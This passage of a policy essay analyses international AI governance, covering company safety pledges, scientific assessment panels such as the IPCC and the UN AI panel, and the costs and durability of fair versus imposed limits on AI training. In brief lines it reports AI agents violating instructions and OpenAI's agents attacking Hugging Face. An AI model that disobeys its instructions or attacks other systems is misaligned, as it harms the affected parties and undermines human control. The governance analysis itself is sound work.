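The original seven companies scored higher on average than those that joined later. A supporter of fair procedure could attribute this to the fact that only the original seven had a say in the text. Another possible explanation is that they included most of the largest AI developers, which publish more about their models in any case. A zero also may not mean a broken promise, because a company may protect its weights well without disclosing it.

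At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025. Mistral, which signed both this pledge and the Code, had missed the deadline.

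Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The scores measure the frameworks' quality against a demanding standard, not the share of the Seoul promises that companies kept. They suggest that a company could technically keep its promise by publishing a fairly weak framework.

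Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments set no deadline for such reports and gave no one the authority to decide whether a company had broken them. The Code, by contrast, requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, normally before release.

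The voluntary promise that failed most clearly was Anthropic's commitment to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. The company made this commitment in its own 2023 safety policy and removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic set this rule for itself, and its staff had probably believed in it, but it still dropped the promise when faced with the prospect of stopping while rivals continued. Finland left the landmine treaty for a similar reason. Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than secretly breaking the promise, and the change didn't clearly conflict with the Code, which lets each signatory decide what risk is acceptable.

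On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord is too recent for anyone to have scored the companies' conduct, and doing so would be hard before the auditors report.

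Meta signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord, but refused to sign the EU's Code. The Code had by far the most open drafting process of the four, and Meta had months of access to the people writing it. The Code was also the most detailed and the only one backed by a law. Nvidia signed the accord and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but neither signed the Code. These companies seem to have found short, unenforceable texts easier to accept than a demanding one they had been invited to help write.

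## Whether shared scientific assessments make rules easier to accept

A developer that doubts its next model is dangerous will resent a strict limit on it, even if the drafters consult the company carefully. A government may also suspect a rival of exaggerating the danger to hold it back. In environmental treaties, governments have tried to settle such doubts by asking scientists from many countries to assess the evidence together. Parties that accept the same account of the problem have one less reason to reject a rule, and they will find it harder to justify breaking it.

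The officials Tokhi and colleagues surveyed expected little from outside expertise, but they were not judging assessments that member states had helped produce.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes three judgments that people make about scientific information. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time to help, credible if they think it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was unbiased and took account of their concerns. Legitimacy in this sense is close to perceived procedural fairness, and it doesn't involve a right to rule because a scientific assessment doesn't require anyone to do anything.

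Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and at first it had more credibility than legitimacy. Its founders concentrated on peer review and vetting participants. Developing countries soon complained that few of their scientists took part and that the work neglected their perspectives. Better measurements would not have answered this complaint, because an Indian official could accept every figure for methane from rice fields and still object to a study that treated a subsistence farmer's emissions like those from a rich country's cars.

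The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 lacked salience. It ran to over 1,000 pages and involved more than 1,500 scientists from around the world (Cash and Clark, *From science to policy*, 2001). But the government delegates it was meant for had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and largely ignored it.

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must be at least minimally relevant, credible and legitimate to several audiences at once, and that improving one of these qualities can damage another. When officials help choose the questions, the answers may be more useful to them but look less scientific. Including more groups may make the process seem fairer, but the questions can become less relevant to what any one government needs to know.

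The evidence for this theory comes from case studies. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) say they chose their cases to explore ideas, not to test them. They found that assessments seemed to need sufficient salience, credibility and legitimacy to be influential, but that these did not guarantee influence. One of their cases does not fit the theory well. Assessments of long-lasting toxic chemicals that focused on Europe and North America had a significant influence on global negotiations, even though most countries lay outside those regions.

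Policymakers may also judge scientific information by other criteria. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on more than 70 interviews with urban water policymakers, concludes that credibility, relevance and legitimacy reflect how scientists see the problem, and that policymakers look for information that is applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. But water officials rarely have to worry that a hostile government has manipulated the science, so legitimacy may matter more between states.

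### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their limits at least every four years against current evidence prepared by expert panels. Governments repeatedly tightened the rules soon after a major assessment. The deadlines below are those for developed countries.

| Assessment | Main finding | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, before the treaty | Continued releases of CFCs would destroy a substantial amount of ozone during the next century | Montreal, 1987: halve CFC use by the end of the century |
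| 1989 | Chlorine and bromine from CFCs and halons caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the agreed cuts would not stop chlorine from building up | London, 1990: end CFC use by 2000 |
| 1991 | Ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer | Copenhagen, 1992: end CFC use by 1996 |

The 1989 finding gave governments a specific reason to tighten the limits, since it showed that even perfect compliance with the 1987 text would not solve the problem. They might have tightened them anyway as substitutes became available.

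Companies responded to the science too. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An assessment led by a single country helped persuade this American company, though DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes.

A separate panel on technology, with many members from industry, advised governments on which uses of CFCs companies could replace and how soon. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this work was central to the treaty's later success. A company could hardly claim that a substitute was impossible when its own engineers, or a competitor's, had helped write a report describing one.

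The panels mainly made the treaty more demanding. They probably had less effect on participation, since China and India joined only after being promised money. They made compliance easier by identifying workable substitutes, which is different from making anyone feel obliged to comply.

The scientific assessments had less influence where a powerful group of users objected. Developed countries had agreed to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. But American farmers said they lacked good alternatives for some crops, and the other members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year.

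### The acid rain model

In the 1970s scientists showed that sulphur from power stations could cross borders and acidify lakes hundreds of kilometres away. European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, and in 1985 some of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The figure was the same for every country and had little scientific basis. Britain, whose emissions were damaging Scandinavian lakes, refused to sign.

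For the next agreement, negotiators used a computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). It estimated where each country's sulphur would land and compared the deposits with the critical load, the most that the local soil and water could absorb without lasting damage. It then searched for the cheapest combination of cuts that would achieve a chosen level of protection.

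Suppose a Norwegian lake district receives 100 tonnes too much sulphur, and preventing a tonne from landing there would cost an upwind country $300 but Norway $1,500. The model would assign most of the cut to the upwind country. This gave negotiators a reason, independent of the skill of each country's diplomats, to ask more of one country than another.

Governments also had reasons to see RAINS as legitimate. Its developers worked at an institute near Vienna that scientific bodies from both sides of the Cold War had founded in 1972. Governments supplied their own emissions data and mapped their own critical loads, so a government that disliked the result might have to dispute its own figures.

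In 1994 the negotiators started from a version of the model's results. They aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between the sulphur being deposited and the critical loads, with a different target for each country. The model indicated that Britain should cut its emissions by nearly 80 per cent by 2000, but Britain negotiated a later deadline and agreed to 80 per cent by 2010.

The shared model therefore changed how negotiators decided how deep the cuts should be and how to divide the burden. It may also have encouraged countries to join, since Britain signed this time. But by then British electricity companies were replacing coal with gas, and EU law already required cuts from large power stations, so signing had become much cheaper.

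The effect of shared assessments on compliance is harder to establish. European sulphur emissions fell by roughly four-fifths in the 25 years after 1990, but partly because heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed. Clark and colleagues report that Stacy VanDeveer, who studied Central and Eastern Europe, attributed the growing influence of acid rain assessments there largely to political change and not to changes in the assessments. In another of their cases, Liliana Andonova compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments that the European Union and World Bank had commissioned. She found that differences in process did matter, from data collection to the final report.

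### The IPCC

The IPCC gives governments an unusually large part in approving its findings. Governments nominate experts, and the panel's elected leaders choose the authors from among them. Experts and governments then comment on successive drafts. Finally, delegates from the member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the full report.

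This procedure makes it difficult for a government to say it never accepted the findings. It also lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014 they edited the summary of a report on reducing emissions to remove figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the material stayed in the longer document.

Approving a scientific assessment does not commit a government to much. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a statement that "welcomed" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave both the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

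The IPCC responded to early complaints from developing countries by setting up a committee on their participation and helping to pay for their experts to attend, but it did not quickly win their full confidence. In 1990 the UN General Assembly put the climate treaty negotiations under its own authority, which many developing countries preferred to leaving them with the IPCC. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, a study of India, found that the IPCC and similar bodies had limited influence there. It gives the lack of Southern experts as one reason. More seats on the panel would have fixed that, but not the other reasons it gives, which are India's limited research capacity and the low priority of global environmental problems in its politics.

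The IPCC's first report helped to start negotiations on the 1992 climate convention, which almost every state joined. The IPCC's work had much less effect on how much states committed to do, since under the Paris Agreement each country still chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but agreement on the facts did not make governments willing to bear the cost of rapid cuts. Because the targets are not binding, states also had little to feel obliged to comply with, so the climate record provides almost no evidence about compliance with strict rules.

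The ozone and climate assessments both had strong scientific support, and the IPCC gave governments more control over the wording than the ozone panels did. The ozone panels still led to stronger commitments, probably because replacing a limited group of chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. A limit on AI training would resemble the climate case if governments believed that their economic growth or military strength depended on larger models.

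### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments supported a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first full edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

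Independent researchers write the text, with support from a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute. An advisory panel comments on the content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, the panel consists of nominees from the 30 countries that Britain invited to the summit and from the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some nominees are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser, and others are academics. The nominees are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

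Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the International AI Safety Report doesn't need governments' line-by-line approval. A government's nominee can object to a passage, but Bengio and the writers decide how to respond. This protects the report's credibility and saves time, but a dissatisfied government can easily protest by withholding its support.

The United States supported the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second in 2026, the report's chairman, Yoshua Bengio, told *Time* magazine. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the second edition, including China, Britain and the European Union. The chairman and basic method were the same for both editions, but the administration in Washington had changed. This suggests that American politics had more to do with the decision than the experts' methods did.

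### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Natorski notes that scholars had proposed modelling AI institutions on the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC, the panel doesn't need governments to approve its conclusions.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied during an open call that autumn. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 of them to the Assembly, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They may not examine military AI, which excludes some of the uses that rival governments fear most.

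No state voted against creating the panel, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Choosing better scientists would not have answered this objection, because it was to the panel itself. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese members.

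The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. On 1 July they released their first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point. The panel warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that evidence of AI agents violating instructions is growing. It also reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

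This last finding supports the case for a shared assessment. A government that can't test a model itself has to trust someone, and it may trust a panel that includes scientists from its own region more readily than it trusts OpenAI or the US Commerce Department. But Bengio leads both international assessments and also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if different people had led them, and a government that distrusts him has a reason to doubt all three.

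### Speed and acceptance

Critics of wide consultation worry that a large panel will publish its findings too late and state them too timidly. The UN panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, which is roughly the time between major IPCC assessments.

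The panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late. The timing of the panel's own publication illustrates the problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that month.

The panel published within four months of its first meeting, so broad membership doesn't have to mean years of delay. It was able to work this quickly partly because it reviewed existing research and didn't need governments to approve the report. It also plans updates during the year and short briefs on particular subjects. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended a similar system, in which working groups would report, update their findings six months later and publish special reports on urgent developments. The Safety Report's team also published a short update in October 2025, between its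 two main editions.

Caution is harder to fix. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, for example, left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet estimate them well. An AI panel could make the same mistake by leaving out a danger that nobody has measured. The UN panel did warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes. But its mandate doesn't let it prescribe policy, so it can't tell negotiators where to set a cap on training runs.

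A single country's experts could work faster and give more specific advice, but rival governments might dismiss the findings. Clark and colleagues describe a long tradition in international relations which holds that governments expect others to use information to manipulate them. Governments are sometimes right to be suspicious. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, relied on false intelligence when he told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

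There has already been a milder example in AI. In September 2025 an American government centre tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominated. The tests may have been accurate, but a Chinese official would have had little reason to treat them as neutral safety advice.

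Some signs suggest that wider participation helps in China. The government voted for the UN panel's members, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) carried Guterres's argument that technological rivals need common ground based on science. Within a week of the preliminary report, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) pointed out that the report's authors came from all five UN regions. But the panel can't impose rules, so the government gave up very little by voting for its members, and none of this shows that China would accept a limit because the panel's findings supported it.

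Wider participation has not won over the United States, which has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. China has 15 per cent. A small group of American and Chinese scientists might therefore influence a limit on AI training more than a panel of 40, if both governments trusted the group. Other countries could reasonably call it unrepresentative, but it could work quickly, and neither government could easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda.

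The group would still need evidence to assess. RAINS worked because governments supplied their own figures and monitoring stations across Europe could check where the sulphur fell. Nobody has a comparable model that links the computation in a training run to the harm the resulting system could do. To build one, researchers would need the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which developers guard as trade secrets and governments may classify. The two countries might more easily agree on a test method that each applies to its own AI systems, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

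## What fair procedures cost and when they repay it

Two governments can usually agree on a rule faster than a hundred can, and speed matters if the thing they want to limit is changing quickly. Premise 5 is that the compliance gained through fair procedures justifies the delay and the less strict rules that come with them. These drawbacks are easier to estimate than the benefits, and the most important benefit, a longer-lasting agreement, is also the most disputed.

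### Delay

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 4.2 months in May. The table below applies a four-month doubling time to the drafting of three agreements.

| Agreement | Drafting | Time taken | Growth in task length over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
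| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | Just over 9 months | About 5-fold |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 (framework convention) to September 1987 | 30 months | About 180-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | About 12 years | Too large to be a sensible forecast |

Longer tasks don't translate directly into greater danger, and the trend may slow. But drafting is only part of the delay. After negotiators finished the text, the Montreal Protocol took more than a year to come into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost five.

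Delay would also allow more capable systems under the same limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 computing operations, and cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of talks, a run just under the cap could produce a system that would have needed about nine times as much computation when the talks began. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took only about four times the proposed cap.

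Monitoring would also get harder, because more people would own advanced chips and governments might have built secret data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that if a developer had already trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control how people ran it as well as how developers trained new ones.

Consultation alone doesn't have to take years. The EU Code's drafters worked fairly quickly, partly because they could reject a comment without anyone's consent. Treaties take longer because each government can refuse to join. Much of the delay therefore comes from giving parties a veto, but procedural fairness requires only that they be heard and given reasons for the decision.

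### Weaker terms

A veto can also weaken the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. If several governments must all approve a new rule, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict it can be. Adding governments makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a great deal of risk, and slows every later change.

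*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a similar choice for AI institutions, which can either bring together countries that already share certain values or accept thin norms to form a broader coalition. In environmental treaties, numerical targets discouraged states from joining, while aid attracted them.

Scher and colleagues would start with a council of just the United States and China, which could admit other powerful states later. This would be quick, and it could be fair to the two countries that matter most, since each would have a full say in negotiating the terms. Most other countries would receive finished terms, with access to AI infrastructure if they joined and possible sanctions if they refused.

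### Whether fair agreements last longer

Fair procedures are supposed to make up for these drawbacks by attracting more members, reducing breaches and making agreements last. The evidence that they make agreements last comes mostly from peace agreements. In the 50 that Druckman and Wagner studied, fairness in the talks and terms had more effect on whether peace lasted than various other features of the conflicts.

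It is less clear whether fair procedures themselves make agreements last. *The role of justice in historical negotiations*, a study of eleven cases, found a strong link between fair terms and durability, while it linked fair procedures to agreements that served both sides' interests.

Equal terms may not help with disarmament. *Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2017) reports that peace agreements were more stable when they gave the parties equal treatment or an equal share of political power, but that agreements requiring equal disarmament were no more stable than others, and sometimes less so. A cap on AI training is more like disarmament than like sharing political power.

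Agreements made under pressure can last. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) examined ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure from outsiders was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure. However, military pressure would be hard to apply to a nuclear power, so limits imposed on the leading AI countries might turn out more like the ceasefires reached under diplomatic or economic pressure.

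Nzelibe (2018) argues in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* that treaties made with little conflict are the most fragile. Interest groups that fight for a treaty at home are organised and willing to defend it later. Investment treaties passed easily through national legislatures because few people knew who would eventually pay for them. When foreign investors began to win expensive cases, several governments withdrew, and few domestic groups tried to stop them. Trade agreements, which had survived much fiercer opposition, seemed far more resilient.

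Nzelibe's main example of resilience, the World Trade Organization, has since weakened. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Treaties can also be ratified easily without a fair procedure. Nzelibe says that many of these treaties only appeared reciprocal, because they bound poorer countries to things that richer ones already did under their own laws. A negotiation in which opponents argued openly and lost might have been fairer and more durable. Still, his argument suggests that a limit on AI would need organised supporters, such as companies that sell safety testing, as well as consultation.

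### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how much the argument depends on durability:

V = d·c·(1 − e^(−h(T−D)))/h

V is the expected protection over T years, measured so that one unit equals a year of full compliance with a limit that prevents every dangerous training run. Depth (d) and compliance (c) both range from 0 to 1. The regime starts after a delay of D years and then fails at a constant rate of h per year. Half of such regimes would fail within 2.3 years of starting if h is 0.3, and within 6.9 years if h is 0.1.

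The inputs below are invented. They compare an imposed regime that is strict and quick but has low compliance with a fair one that is slower and weaker but has higher compliance. The last two rows swap the two regimes' failure rates.

| Regime | d | c | h | D | V over 3 years | V over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.51 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.49 | 2.81 |
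| Imposed, but as durable as the fair one | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 2.99 |
| Fair, but as fragile as the imposed one | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.55 |

With the original inputs, the imposed regime gives almost twice as much protection as the fair one over three years. The two are equal after about 4.6 years, and over ten years the fair regime gives almost twice as much. That advantage comes almost entirely from its lower failure rate. The imposed regime would give more protection over ten years too if it had the same low rate, and the two would be almost level if the fair regime failed at the higher rate.

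Over ten years, the fair talks could last about six and a half years before the two regimes became equal, so delay matters less than one might expect. But the formula treats all years alike and assumes that protection missed early on does no lasting harm. The best argument for acting quickly is that a disaster in the first two years would make the fair regime's later durability worthless. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years should care much more about the 0.90 and 0.49 than about the ten-year results.

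Supporters of fair procedure can reasonably reply that nobody may be able to impose a strict limit on the countries that matter most. The United States can restrict China's supply of chips, but it can't force China to admit inspectors. No country could impose a limit on the United States. For these two countries, the realistic alternative to a negotiated limit may be no limit.

### When one defector is enough

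The model also treats 85 per cent compliance as 85 per cent of the benefit, which makes little sense if a single dangerous system could cause a disaster.

If five developers could build such a system, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of defecting while the agreement lasted, the chance that none would defect would be 59 per cent. Lowering each developer's chance of defecting to 2 per cent would raise that figure to 90 per cent.

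In the Vietnamese trial, a fair hearing reduced non-compliance by about a tenth. The same effect here would lower each developer's chance of defecting only from 10 to about 9 per cent, and raise the chance that none defects to 62 per cent. Even if the trial's full gain of six percentage points carried over, that chance would be 82 per cent, still below 90 per cent.

Verification seems more likely to produce the larger change because it affects whether a party gains by cheating. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that value mutual compliance at 1 and victory in an unrestricted AI race at 1.5. They give the race a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and value both catastrophe and defeat at 0. Cheating first is therefore worth 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheater's chance of winning, which exceeds the value of mutual compliance only if that chance is above 74 per cent.

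If a government could hide a project long enough to have a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 1.22 times as much to it as the agreement. If inspectors found the project early and reduced the chance to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81 times as much. Fairness could prevent the first kind of cheating without inspectors only if the government's sense of obligation outweighed a gain of more than a fifth of the agreement's value, and nobody has measured whether it would.

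The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. A government that valued victory at 2 instead of 1.5 would have reason to cheat whenever its chance of winning was above 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a global catastrophe, so the model can understate how attractive racing is.

Research on peace agreements also supports verification. Werner and Yuen (2005) accept in *Making and Keeping Peace* that better monitoring and more serious consequences for breaking an agreement can help former enemies cooperate, though they argue that other factors matter.

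Fair procedures could help make verification possible. Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, but China and the United States would both have to agree to let inspectors into their data centres. If fair talks persuaded them to agree, the talks might reduce defection much more than any feeling of obligation would.

The chance that no one defects also depends on the number of developers. With 25 developers, each with a 2 per cent chance of defecting, it would fall back to 60 per cent. This is another reason to negotiate quickly, since cheaper training would let more companies build dangerous systems during the talks.

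### A quick limit followed by a review

Governments could avoid some of this trade-off by imposing a limit quickly and negotiating its replacement while the first limit is in force. In the illustrative model, if the imposed regime starts after three months and the fair one replaces it after two years, protection is 1.14 over three years and 3.46 over ten, higher than under either regime alone.

These figures hold only if imposing the first limit doesn't harm the later talks. If resentment raised the second regime's failure rate from 0.1 to more than about 0.18, the combination would give less protection over ten years than waiting for a fair agreement. A modest first limit with a firm end date might therefore be safer than a very strict one with no end date.

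Finke proposes a version of this for AI. The ozone treaties began with a convention in which countries promised research and left binding limits for later. Finke would reverse the order because AI is developing much faster. A five-year cap would apply from the start, and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, such as progress on preventing misuse and loss of control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

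Finke notes that with a fixed end date, developers might spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the cap expired, and interest groups could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. But an end date would also give weaker states some influence, a kind of leverage that non-nuclear states gave up when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995.

What happens if the review fails also matters. Under Finke's plan, a government might be able to end the cap just by withholding its agreement. Under the chip rules Aarne and Petrie propose, each version would expire after perhaps three months, but a majority of the approving governments could extend it while they negotiated the next one. No single government could then shut the system down, though if there were only three approvers, two together could still threaten to.

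Firm penalties could also improve a fairly drafted rule by raising compliance. In the model, raising the fair regime's compliance from 0.85 to 0.95 increases its protection over ten years from 2.81 to 3.14. Over three years, the higher compliance makes little difference because the rule still starts two years late. Penalties would therefore be a poor substitute for an interim limit if the danger were close.

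Where even an interim cap is politically impossible, governments could start with weaker measures. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends starting with domestic schemes, bilateral agreements or groups of AI laboratories, but warns that organisations might file detailed plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Inspectors and officials could learn to work together through these measures, but the measures wouldn't stop a dangerous training run in the meantime.

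### Terms for leaving

A party may refuse to join if it fears being trapped in a bad agreement. A notice period lets it leave while giving the other parties more security than if it could leave overnight. According to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), the default is twelve months when a treaty allows withdrawal without specifying a notice period. Finke's proposal of four months is shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

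Longer notice periods for withdrawal might not discourage states from joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed data on 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. One explanation is that long notice protects each member from others leaving suddenly. But few agreements had such long periods, and states also preferred the kind of withdrawal clause they had signed before.

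A long notice period can also keep a country in an agreement until its government changes. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) uses the Paris Agreement as an example. No member could leave for the first three years, and then it had to give a year's notice. The first American withdrawal therefore took effect only in November 2020, the day after President Trump lost the election, and the United States was out for just 107 days. The second withdrawal took only a year because the three-year wait had passed.

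Huikuri and Shim studied more than 2,500 investment treaties and found that democracies that exported capital tended to want longer commitments from autocratic partners and more flexible ones from other democracies. The United States might therefore want to bind China to an AI agreement for many years, but that commitment would also bind future American presidents. The two governments might find it easier to agree on a moderate notice period for withdrawal than on a very long one.

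Article XV of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It goes further. It would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to help inspectors make sure it couldn't build dangerous AI after it left. This would prevent a country from escaping the limit by leaving the treaty. But a government that had decided it needed larger models for its security would have little reason to cooperate, and the other members would have to decide whether to force it to.
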